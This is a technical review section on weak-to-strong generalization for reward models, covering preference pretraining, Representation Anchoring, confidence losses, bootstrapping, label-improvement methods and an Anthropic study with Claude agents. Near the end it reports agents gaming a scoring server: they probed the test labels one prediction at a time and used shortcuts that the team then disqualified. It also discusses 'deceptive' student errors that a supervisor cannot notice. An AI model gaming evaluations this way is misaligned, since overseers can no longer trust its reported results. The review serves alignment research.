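These results provide little evidence about reward models. Burns and colleagues don't name the tasks they used for these methods, though they do for some others in the same list, such as language tasks and chess for one that discards uncertain weak labels. They call the experiments preliminary and say that better tuning might change the outcome. They also point out that their students were already bad at copying their supervisors, so regularization could matter more where the student can fit the weak labels well.

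### Learning from public votes first

A more ambitious approach gives the body some practice at judging answers. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called this preference model pretraining. It adds a stage between ordinary pretraining and training on the raters' comparisons:

1. The team built pairs of better and worse texts from public sources. These were Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that other editors had reverted as suspected vandalism.
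2. They turned each pair into two simpler ones. If text A beat text B, the model had to score A higher with the label "GOOD" than with "BAD", and B higher with "BAD" than with "GOOD".
3. They trained a preference model (another name for a reward model) on millions of these pairs. A text-prediction loss on the better text of each pair also helped.
4. They finetuned the result on a much smaller dataset for the task they cared about.

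Relabeling the pairs in the second step improved accuracy by about 5 points after finetuning on 500 pairs and 2 points after 5,000, even though the original pairs already had the form that a reward model needs. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained on rankings learns one fixed ordering of texts, which it then has to unlearn if the new task orders them differently. An experiment with synthetic data seemed to confirm this. This suggests that in weak-to-strong training, forum voters' tastes could become a competing concept in the student.

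The experiments used models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters and seven datasets: human comparisons of summaries, a test of picking the most plausible continuation, and five sets of moral judgments. With 500 finetuning pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models above about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less.

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to about 15 million pairs, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each pair consists of two answers to the same Stack Exchange question, with the one that got more net votes labeled as preferred. In a preliminary test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs agreed with 62.8% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. A model trained only on pairs from the mathematics forum agreed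 with 62.9%. The models evidently learned something about preference from public votes that carries over to other subjects.

The benefit of more data and larger models depended on the test. With more data, models of every size got steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors, but only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently on tests with correct answers, such as mathematics and code. On subjective preferences, more votes did not lower the loss at any size, and the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to style, because some raters reward long or heavily formatted answers while the models came to rely on style less. After they corrected for length and formatting, the largest model was better on two of the three subjective tests.

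They then finetuned models on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without the stage of public votes. These are the accuracies on the Chatbot Arena comparisons, corrected for style:

| Finetuning data | 7B, no votes | 7B, votes first | 72B, no votes | 72B, votes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | 63.32% | 64.93% | 64.76% | 66.68% |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | 63.22% | 63.86% | 65.12% | 66.94% |
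| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | 66.18% | 66.78% | 68.14% | 68.93% |

The gains are 0.6 to 1.9 points, larger for the larger model and smallest with the largest finetuning dataset. Scores on some other tests changed more. After finetuning on HelpSteer2, for example, the larger model's accuracy at judging code rose from 60.75% to 69.30%, and the smaller model's rose from 57.68% to 60.96%.

### Whether the gains would carry over

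None of these experiments had a weak supervisor. The clearest benefit of changing the initialization was that the model needed fewer labels. A weak supervisor can label every available comparison, so a shortage of labels is not the obvious problem in the 2023 result. Needing fewer labels could still help indirectly, if the student learned the right concept before it learned the supervisor's errors.

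There is some evidence for how that might work. Wang and colleagues found that, very early in training, the model got 82% of validation pairs right when the longer answer had won and 57% when it had not. Accuracy then held steady on the pairs where the longer answer had won, and rose slowly on the others over millions of examples. A student that begins from a base model would train on the weak labels at the start of this process, when length is an easy cue. A student already trained on the public votes would rely on length less, but it could start relying on length more again if the weak labels favor longer answers.

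As with generative finetuning, the effect on the performance gap recovered (PGR) depends on which models get the extra stage, and the HelpSteer2 results give an idea of how large the difference could be. Suppose that the 7-billion-parameter model is the supervisor, the 72-billion-parameter model is the ceiling, and a student trained on weak labels would recover 10% of the gap without public votes. The student's figures here are hypothetical:

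| Models that learn from public votes first | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.32% | 63.46% | 64.76% | 10% |
| Student and ceiling; student gains as much as the ceiling | 63.32% | 65.38% | 66.68% | 61% |
| All three; student gains as much as the ceiling | 64.93% | 65.38% | 66.68% | 26% |
| All three; student gains as much as the supervisor | 64.93% | 65.07% | 66.68% | 8% |

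Most of the rise to 61% comes from the supervisor not getting the extra training stage. If all three models were first trained on the votes, PGR could more than double or fall slightly, depending on whether the student keeps the large model's extra benefit from that stage when it is trained on weak labels. Measuring this would take an experiment on a benchmark with a gap wider than the one to three points here.

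A second problem is that the votes are human supervision, which a weak-to-strong experiment is supposed to withhold from the student. Ordinary pretraining text also contains judgments about which answers people like, but this stage trains the student directly on millions of them. Developers of a superhuman model could collect public votes too, but the voters would be no better than the raters at judging superhuman answers.

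Askell and colleagues tried a version that needs no votes on the losing text. They kept the human-written "good" text and replaced the "bad" text with text from a 3-billion-parameter model. This version transferred better to the two datasets that contain machine-written text. If the model wrote better than people do, the labels would be backwards.

A fairer experiment would replace the human votes with the weak supervisor's labels on millions of pairs of forum answers, and train the student on those before the main comparisons. If the student still improved, the gain would come from practice at comparing answers. If it improved only with human votes, the gain would come from the human judgment in them.

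### Representation Anchoring

Another approach keeps the original initialization and tries to stop training from erasing it. Le and colleagues proposed Representation Anchoring after finding that students could beat their supervisor on the dataset they trained on but gain little on others. They used three helpfulness datasets (Anthropic's helpfulness data, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (Anthropic's harmlessness data, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained the supervisor and student on one dataset, then tested them on that dataset and the other two in its category.

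The earlier methods failed in different ways. A Llama student naively finetuned on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on that dataset but only 54.4%, not far above chance, on Anthropic's helpfulness data. A Qwen student trained with the 2023 confidence loss on Anthropic's harmlessness data did worse than its supervisor on both of the other harmlessness datasets. With SEAM, a method in which the strong model helps to write the weak labels, a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by almost 10 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data but trailed it by nearly 16 points on HelpSteer3 itself.

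Le and colleagues suspected that weak labels push the student's internal features toward quirks of the training data. Their method keeps a frozen copy of the student as it was before training. Both models read the same response, and the student pays a penalty when its activations differ from the copy's. For a response with $n$ tokens and $k$ activations per token in the final layer, the distance is

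$$D(d,c) = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{frozen}} \rVert^2$$

The sum covers only the tokens of the response, not those of the prompt. The training loss adds the distances for both responses to the usual preference loss:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda\,\big[D(d,c_1) + D(d,c_2)\big]$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps the student close to its starting point, and $\lambda = 0$ is naive finetuning. Running the frozen copy made training about 14% slower in one representative run, but the finished reward model doesn't need the copy.

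The experiments used two model families, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model supervising an 8-billion-parameter one and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising an 8-billion-parameter one. All used LoRA with rank 16 and three passes over the data. The table gives each student's lead over its supervisor in percentage points, calculated from accuracies averaged over three runs. The last two columns average the results on the two datasets that the models did not train on.

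| Models and training data | Same data, naive | Same data, anchored | Other data, naive | Other data, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| Llama, Anthropic helpfulness | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Llama, Anthropic harmlessness | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama, PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama, RAIL | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
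| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | −3.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen, Anthropic helpfulness | 0.5 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | −0.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Qwen, Anthropic harmlessness | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen, RAIL | −0.5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

On the training data, anchoring never did worse than naive finetuning and was 1.1 points better on average. On the other datasets, the advantage averaged 0.9 points and was much less consistent. A good part of that advantage comes from the first row, which is also the setting where the team chose $\lambda$ (by validation accuracy on HelpSteer3, not by transfer). Without that row, the average is about 0.6 points.

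Le and colleagues report that anchoring was best or tied for best among the four methods in 41 of 60 comparisons. These comparisons aren't all independent, because each transfer result counts twice, once as the student's lead on the new dataset and once as that lead minus any loss on the training data. The two are identical when there was no loss. Several of the reported leads for anchoring also don't match the reported accuracies. For the Qwen student that moved from PKU-SafeRLHF to RAIL, the reported lead is 1.85 points, but the accuracies differ by 0.93. Recounting from the accuracies gives 36 of 60. By accuracy alone, anchoring was the best method in 11 of the 24 tests on new datasets, more than any other method.

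Transfer stayed negative in one case, where the anchored Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, 2.6 points below its supervisor and also below the naive student. Other values of $\lambda$ didn't fix this, and neither did anchoring the middle layers. The weak labels probably didn't cause the negative transfer, since the same large model scored 58.4% when trained on HelpSteer3's original labels, also below the weak supervisor's 59.4%. HelpSteer3's preferences seem to match those of Anthropic's raters poorly, and the larger Qwen model may have learned HelpSteer3's preferences better.

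The averages also suggest that weak labels cause only a small part of the accuracy lost in transfer. Naive students were 6.4 points less accurate on a new dataset than a model of the same size trained on that dataset's original labels. Students trained on the original labels of their own dataset were still 5.2 points less accurate, so weak labels accounted for only 1.2 points. Anchoring reduced the 1.2-point loss to 0.2 but did not change the 5.2-point loss.

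### What anchoring preserves

Simpler ways of holding the student back did some of the same work. For the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, Le and colleagues compared five alternatives to anchoring, with these leads over the supervisor:

| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic helpfulness | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Blend of the trained and starting weights | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
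| Early stopping on validation data | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| LoRA with rank 8 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Penalty on distance from the starting weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Representation Anchoring | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

The penalty on weights did best on UltraFeedback, and anchoring did best on the other two. The penalty resembles the weight decay that failed in 2023, but it pulls the weights toward their pretrained values instead of toward zero, so it protects what the model knew at the start. The 2023 null result is therefore weak evidence against protecting pretrained features. Results on the Qwen models were less encouraging. On HelpSteer3, early stopping and the smaller LoRA rank both left the student further behind its supervisor than naive finetuning did.

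Of the three anchoring strengths tested ($\lambda$ = 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001), the smallest gave the best or tied-best accuracy in all nine tests. An even smaller value might have done better. The student whose activations stayed closest to the starting model was not the best one, so some change in the features was useful.

To test whether the anchored features contained more information about preferences, Le and colleagues froze three Llama students and trained a linear probe on each with HelpSteer3's original labels. The probe on the anchored student reached 75.2%, against 71.1% for the naive student, and it led by 4.9 points on Anthropic's data and 0.9 on UltraFeedback. This fits the idea that naive finetuning makes preferences harder to read from the activations. However, they report no probe on the starting model, so we can't tell whether anchoring preserved information that was already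 there. All three probes were also less accurate on HelpSteer3 than the students' own scores, whereas Burns and colleagues found the opposite on language tasks. The probes therefore probably missed some of what the students had learned about that dataset.

In a small downstream test, the Llama reward models had to pick the best of four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. On average, the anchored models picked it 2.2 percentage points more often than the naive ones.

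On their own training data, these naive students were on average only 1 point less accurate than the ceiling, and the anchored ones matched it. The 2023 students had a much larger gap left to close, and anchoring could help them only if their starting features already separated good answers from bad. If a base model represents preferences weakly, holding it near its starting point would keep that representation weak. It would then make more sense to apply the anchor after generative finetuning, so that the frozen copy already has the improved features.

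## Other training methods and later tests on public preference data

Representation Anchoring limits how far weak labels can move a student. In 2023 Burns and colleagues got their largest gains on language tasks by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, and on chess by putting models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the student. Neither method fixed reward modeling. Researchers have since tried both on public preference data, and in 2026 a group of AI agents found methods that appear to recover nearly the whole gap between two small models.

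### The confidence loss

Naive finetuning penalizes a student for being surer than its supervisor, even when the student is right. The confidence loss offsets this by mixing the student's own answer into the training target. If $p$ is the student's probability, $q$ is the supervisor's and CE is the cross-entropy, then

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(p, q) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(p, \hat p), \qquad \hat p = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

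Here $\hat p$ is the student's current answer, rounded to yes or no at the threshold $t$. The formula is equivalent to cross-entropy with a blended target, $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha \hat p$.

In the earlier example, $c_2$ is clearly the better response, and the supervisor gives it 0.6 while the student gives it 0.95. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target becomes 0.90 and the student's loss drops from 1.23 to about 0.35. Lowering the student's prediction to 0.6 would now raise the loss to 0.55.

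Burns and colleagues increased $\alpha$ from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training, so the weak labels mostly determine the target at the start. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. Once $\alpha$ reaches its maximum, if the threshold is near 0.5, the target is never on the opposite side from the student's current answer. A weak label can then make the student less sure about a comparison, but only updates from other comparisons can reverse its answer.

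Burns and colleagues set the threshold $t$ separately for each batch so that exactly half of the examples were above it, which assumes that half of the correct answers are "yes". This was roughly true because they had balanced their language datasets. The adjustment made little difference on most datasets and a large one on a few. Comparisons are already balanced if the order of the two responses is random, so this assumption is unlikely to be why the method fails on preferences.

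On the language tasks, the confidence loss helped when the student was much larger than its supervisor and was slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students. It also reduced overfitting. For large gaps, ground-truth early stopping raised PGR by only about 5 points with the confidence loss, compared with 15 points with naive finetuning. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's answers matched the ground truth more often than they matched its supervisor's labels.

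Burns and colleagues give detailed results for the confidence loss only on language tasks. For reward modeling, OpenAI's announcement mentions only that the method didn't work on ChatGPT preference data, without explaining why. The formula suggests this is because the loss strengthens whatever the student predicts when $\alpha$ has finished rising. That helps the student avoid copying its supervisor's mistakes if it has learned the right concept by then, but a student whose predictions are barely better than the supervisor's becomes more confident without becoming much more accurate.

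The confidence loss might achieve little, as the earlier example of a reward model with a PGR of 10% shows. That student disagreed with its supervisor on 15% of comparisons and was right in 54% of those disagreements. If the confidence loss doubled the number of disagreements and the student was still right in 54% of them, its gain would rise from 1.2 points to 2.4 and its PGR from 10% to 20%.

Le and colleagues tried the confidence loss on six public preference datasets and found that it performed similarly to naive finetuning, often well on the training dataset but unreliably on others. For example, their Qwen student trained with this loss on PKU-SafeRLHF beat the naive student on that dataset but was 0.39 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

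A simpler way to use confidence is to throw away the labels the supervisor is unsure of. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60% accurate, and stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate. The weakest reward-model supervisors were about 60% accurate, so the method looks promising there, but Burns and colleagues report it only for language tasks and chess. Accuracy also means something slightly different for comparisons, since some of the supervisor's apparent errors would be errors by the human raters.

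### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Bootstrapping replaces one large step from supervisor to student with several small ones. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next, and so on. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate sizes, for three rounds of training. Bootstrapping raised PGR substantially on chess, especially for the largest students. In preliminary experiments, it improved results slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

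They find this unsurprising. On chess, recovery was good across narrow gaps and poor across wide ones, so taking only narrow steps made sense. On reward modeling, PGR stayed roughly constant or rose as the gap widened, so narrow steps had no such advantage.

A calculation shows that the difference between "constant" and "rose" matters. Suppose four models of increasing size reach 60%, 64%, 68% and 72% when trained on human labels. The smallest model supervises the largest, either directly or through the two in between, and each student recovers a fixed share of the gap between its supervisor's accuracy and its own ceiling (all of these numbers are invented):

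| Share of the gap that a student recovers | One step | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% across the full gap, 40% from the next size down | 60.0% (PGR 0%) | 67.3% (PGR 61%) |
| 10% at any distance | 61.2% (PGR 10%) | 62.2% (PGR 19%) |
| 10% across the full gap, 5% from the next size down | 61.2% (PGR 10%) | 61.2% (PGR 10%) |

The top row resembles chess. If PGR on reward modeling rose with the gap, as in the bottom row, bootstrapping would gain nothing, which is what Burns and colleagues found. If PGR was constant, three steps should have nearly doubled it, because each student recovers 10% of the remaining gap. But that would add only one point of accuracy, which preliminary experiments could easily miss. Alternatively, the intermediate models may have been worse supervisors than their accuracy suggests, since their labels would contain errors copied from the smallest model as well as their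 own.

Bootstrapping did help in one later experiment on preferences. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, used preference optimization, which trains an assistant directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. Students supervised by the two smallest GPT-2 models performed worse than their supervisors, so a wide gap hurt performance, as in chess. Adding an intermediate model between the supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model made the Mistral model more accurate. Both results fit the idea that bootstrapping works where recovery falls as the gap widens.

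### Tests on public preference data

OpenAI hasn't released the ChatGPT comparisons, so checking whether reward models generally recover little requires other data. OpenAI's public code for the experiment includes Anthropic's preference data, but Mulgund and Pabbaraju left that dataset out because no model seemed to beat guessing on it. If the ceiling is near chance, there is almost no gap to recover, and PGR is meaningless.

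Yang and colleagues built on the same code and had more success with CAI-Harmless, an improved version of Anthropic's data in which the better response is the less harmful one. They split it into three sets of 4,000 comparisons, one for training on the original labels, one for training on weak labels and one for testing. They used four sizes of GPT-2 and two larger OPT models, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters. The setup otherwise followed the 2023 experiment closely, with a single scoring output and one pass over the data.

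The student beat its supervisor in most pairings. Yang and colleagues ran each experiment once, presented the accuracies as charts and didn't calculate PGR, so their result confirms that weak-to-strong gains occur on public comparisons but doesn't measure their size precisely.

They mainly studied which comparisons a student gets wrong. They trained some students on weak harmlessness labels together with a conflicting goal, such as helpfulness, and collected the comparisons that these students got wrong but a student trained without the conflicting goal got right. They then measured the share of these comparisons for which the large model's ceiling version was confident of the right answer and the weak supervisor was not. This share was around 20% or more in every reward-modeling experiment and over 50% in some, and it grew with the gap between the models.

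Yang and colleagues call this deception, though they measured only where the errors fall, not whether the student intended anything. The result is still a reason not to rely on accuracy alone, because two students with the same PGR could differ in how many of their errors the supervisor can notice.

Much of the later work on public preference data skips the reward model. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a weak model learns from the human labels on 34,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, a fifth of the dataset, and then labels the rest for a stronger model to train on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained assistants with direct preference optimization, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 7-billion-parameter one. They measured success by win rate, with GPT-4o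 as the judge.

The table shows where naive finetuning ended up in the experiments that report all three scores.

| Experiment | Measure | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues, Llama, HelpSteer3 | Accuracy | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 32% |
| Le and colleagues, Llama, Anthropic helpfulness | Accuracy | 69.5% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 99% |
| Le and colleagues, Llama, PKU-SafeRLHF | Accuracy | 85.9% | 90.8% | 89.3% | Over 100% |
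| Jeon and colleagues, Anthropic harmlessness | Win rate | 59.8% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 23% |
| Jeon and colleagues, supervisor from summaries, student on human-sounding chat | Win rate | 57.5% | 67.9% | 83.0% | 41% |

Recovery on preference data ranged from negative PGR to more than the full gap. The low end is the Qwen student that Le and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3, which isn't in the table and ended up 3.1 points below its supervisor. Every row in the table is above the 10% that OpenAI reported, but the win rates measure assistants, not reward models, and Le and colleagues' students already followed instructions, which probably made the right concept easier to find.

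### Improving the weak labels

Some methods try to give the student better labels rather than change how it learns. *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proposes one such framework, SEAM, motivated by two objections to existing methods. The weak model can't label well beyond what it knows, and letting the strong model have the final say is risky because that model has not yet been aligned with what people want.

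In SEAM, the pretrained strong model writes reasons for judging a comparison one way or the other, based on stated principles, and the weak model then chooses the final label. The strong student trains on those labels, so it benefits indirectly from its own knowledge while the aligned weak model still makes the decision.

When Le and colleagues tested SEAM on reward models, it often improved transfer to other datasets but greatly reduced performance on the training dataset. The Llama student described earlier scored nearly 16 points below its supervisor on HelpSteer3 but 6.25 points above it on UltraFeedback. Their Qwen student trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data scored 5.49 points above its supervisor on UltraFeedback but below it on the helpfulness data.

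One possible explanation is that the strong model's reasons express a general idea of a good answer, while each dataset also reflects its raters' particular tastes. The student would then learn something from the labels that transfers to other datasets, but less about what this dataset's raters preferred. If so, SEAM would be poorly suited to data like OpenAI's, where the test measures agreement with the raters' own choices. Le and colleagues don't test this explanation, and a 16-point difference seems large to come from taste alone.

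Jeon and colleagues use several weak supervisors instead of one. Their method, RAVEN, starts with three copies of the weak model trained from different random seeds. The student first trains only on examples where all three agree, with equal weight on each. It then trains on everything, and the training adjusts both the student and the weights $\theta_1, \theta_2, \theta_3$ in the combined label

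$$q = \theta_1 q_1 + \theta_2 q_2 + \theta_3 q_3, \qquad \theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3 = 1$$

The initial stage is meant to keep an untrained student from lowering its loss by favoring whichever supervisor happens to resemble it. This could happen because the weights change to bring the combined label closer to the student's predictions. In image-classification tests, the most accurate supervisor usually got the largest weight, even though the student never saw the correct labels.

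On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, RAVEN raised PGR from 23% to 53%, again measured by assistants' win rates. A plain average of the three supervisors gave 22%, so the gain came from the other parts of the method, not merely from having more labels per comparison. The supervisors differ only in their random seeds, and nobody has shown that the method would help much if they all shared the same bias, such as a preference for long answers.

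### Anthropic's study with AI agents

The largest reported recovery on preference data comes from Wen and colleagues. Their weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and their student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model like the student in OpenAI's experiment. They trained the models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on data from the same two datasets and from two reward model benchmarks, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

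Two of the authors tuned four earlier methods by hand: naive finetuning, finetuning only on the labels the supervisor was confident about, a form of unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the weak supervisor judge. The best recovered 0.23 of the gap.

Most baselines did about as badly on math and code as on preference data, so preferences weren't unusually hard in this setup. This complicates the contrast between preferences and language tasks in the 2023 results. Some of those language tasks were probably in the pretraining data of OpenAI's models, whereas Wen and colleagues made sure that models couldn't solve their tests by recalling memorized pretraining data. So the 2023 language tasks may have been unusually easy, rather than preferences being unusually hard. This is only a possibility, because the newer experiment has a much smaller gap between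 the models and mixes test data from different sources.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the chat-preference problem. Each had its own workspace with no access to the labels, and could propose ideas, write code and train models. The agents shared findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. The team gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as interpretability or reweighting the data. After five days, a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000, the best PGR was 0.97.

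Agents without assigned directions all settled on similar ideas, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. They made slower progress but still reached almost three times the human baseline.

Wen and colleagues' post describes five of the methods, which scored from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the one that scored 0.97. Two of the five show how the agents got such high scores from the same weak labels.

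### Correcting labels with the strong model's opinion

EM Posterior scored 0.78. It treats each weak label as unreliable evidence and combines it with the strong base model's own prediction.

1. The untrained strong model answers which of two responses, A or B, is better. It does this with several prompt wordings and with the responses in both orders. For each version, the method records the margin, $\log P(\text{A}) - \log P(\text{B})$.
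2. For each comparison, it collects signs of how reliable the weak label is. These are the supervisor's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary between versions, and whether they point the same way as the weak label.
3. It estimates how often the supervisor says "A" when A really is better ($r$) and when B is better ($s$), and allows both rates to depend on those signs. No correct labels are available, so it picks the rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
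4. It combines the two sources with Bayes' rule. If the strong model's margins imply a probability $\pi$ that A is better, and the supervisor chose A, the corrected label is

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)s}$$

5. The student trains on the corrected labels. Its predictions, which should now be better than the untrained model's, feed into new estimates of the supervisor's reliability and a new set of labels. The method does this twice.

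Suppose (with invented numbers) that the supervisor chooses A, but the strong model gives A only a 0.2 probability of being better. If the supervisor is unreliable on such comparisons, with $r = 0.6$ and $s = 0.4$, the corrected label is 0.27, and the student learns that B is probably better. If the supervisor is reliable, with $r = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$, the corrected label is 0.69, which still favors A.

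The confidence loss also lets the student's prediction override the weak label, but it weights the two in the same proportion for every example. EM Posterior can keep the supervisor's label on one comparison and reverse it on the next. But it needs the strong model's predictions to be useful before any training. If $\pi$ is 0.5 everywhere, the unreliable supervisor's label above becomes 0.6, and no choice is reversed unless the supervisor is wrong more often than right.

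### Rewarding consistent answers

The method that scored 0.93 relies on the fact that a good judge should reach the same verdict when the two responses swap places.

1. For each layer of the strong model, the method trains a Contrast-Consistent Search probe, which needs no labels. It keeps the layer where the probe fits best. The probe can't tell which end of its direction means "better", so the method chooses the end that agrees with most of the weak labels.
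2. It weights each comparison. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, the weight is close to zero, since one of them must be wrong.
3. The student trains for one pass on a sample drawn according to these weights.
4. The method then makes small random changes to the student's weights and tests them on 200 unlabeled training comparisons. It moves the student toward the changes that make its answers more confident and more consistent, as measured by the average of

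$$\big(1 - |\,p_{AB} - (1 - p_{BA})\,|\big)\cdot|\,2p_{AB} - 1\,|$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that the response shown first is better, and $p_{BA}$ is the same probability after the responses swap places.

5. It repeats all of this for 16 random seeds and combines the predictions, leaving out the most extreme ones.

A student that gives 0.9 to whichever response comes first scores only 0.16 on this measure, while one that gives 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other scores 0.8. But the measure doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. A student that confidently preferred the longer response every time would also score well, so the earlier steps have to point the student toward the right concept.

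This method wouldn't carry over unchanged to the reward models in OpenAI's experiment. Those models score each response separately, so swapping the responses always gives exactly the opposite answer. The consistency term would equal 1 for every comparison, so the method would reward only confidence. Part of the gain in Wen and colleagues' setup could come from correcting a bias toward one position, which these reward models don't have.

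Combining models, as with the 16 seeds here, usually improves accuracy, but the post doesn't describe a similar ensemble for the ceiling. If the ceiling was a single model, PGR would partly measure the benefit of averaging.

Simpler methods also did well. One trained the student for two passes on the half of the data where the supervisor was most confident, then for three passes on all the data at half the learning rate. This method scored 0.68, while the hand-tuned baselines, which included training only on confident labels, scored no higher than 0.23. Another method kept only the half of the comparisons whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representations, and scored 0.75.

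All five published methods rely more on some weak labels than on others, and most use the strong model to decide which. Their success suggests that the 4-billion-parameter base model could already tell many of the supervisor's wrong labels from its correct ones. That would be hard to explain if the model had learned almost nothing about what makes an answer good.

### How far to trust the 0.97

The agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, and each submission returned a score on the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set. Some agents deliberately exploited it by training with many random seeds, keeping the model that scored best and using it to train the next one. Others changed one prediction at a time and checked whether PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers report that a cap on submissions would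 prevent this only if it were very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

Picking the best of many scores can inflate the result even when nobody cheats. If the standard error of each PGR were 0.05, the best of 100 equally good submissions would be about 0.13 too high on average. An error of that size couldn't explain the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily change the order of the leading methods. Repeated feedback could also lead the agents to fit peculiarities of the test data, which would add to the error.

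To check for this, the team applied two of the agents' methods to the math and code tests, allowing only the settings to change. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on math and 0.47 on code. The other method, which relies on the strong model's untrained predictions, recovered 0.75 on math but hurt performance on code, where those predictions were much weaker.

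An AI method that scores 0.47 on a new kind of task still does twice as well as the best hand-tuned baseline. But the math and code tests are weaker evidence than the scores suggest, because the agents had found shortcuts in both. On math problems, the most common answer was often the correct one, and on code the agents could run the programs or work out which model had written them. These shortcuts also worked on the out-of-distribution test data. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that used them, and that the transferred methods came from the chat task, where the team thought shortcuts were least likely.

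The tests are also limited to small models, which the team chose so that each training run would take less than two hours. The team expects some of the methods not to work on larger models.

### The production test

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset comparing the helpfulness of chat responses. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account calls the method the agents' "most effective", but the technical post identifies it as the label-correction approach, which had scored 0.78. No production result has appeared for the method that scored 0.97.

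The researchers traced the failure to the strong base model. When they asked it to choose between A and B, its margins on the production comparisons were too small to correct many labels. In the formula above, $\pi$ was presumably close to 0.5, so the corrected labels would have stayed near what the weak labels already implied.

Sonnet 4's base model may represent preferences more strongly than this result suggests. Internal Coherence Maximization, the unsupervised search described earlier, got useful preference labels from the same family of models. That method shows the model many other labeled comparisons before it judges each one, whereas the production test took a single-token answer without that context. Wen and colleagues also suspect that they failed to elicit what the model had learned. They had not tried letting it reason before answering, or comparing the probabilities it assigns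 to the responses themselves.
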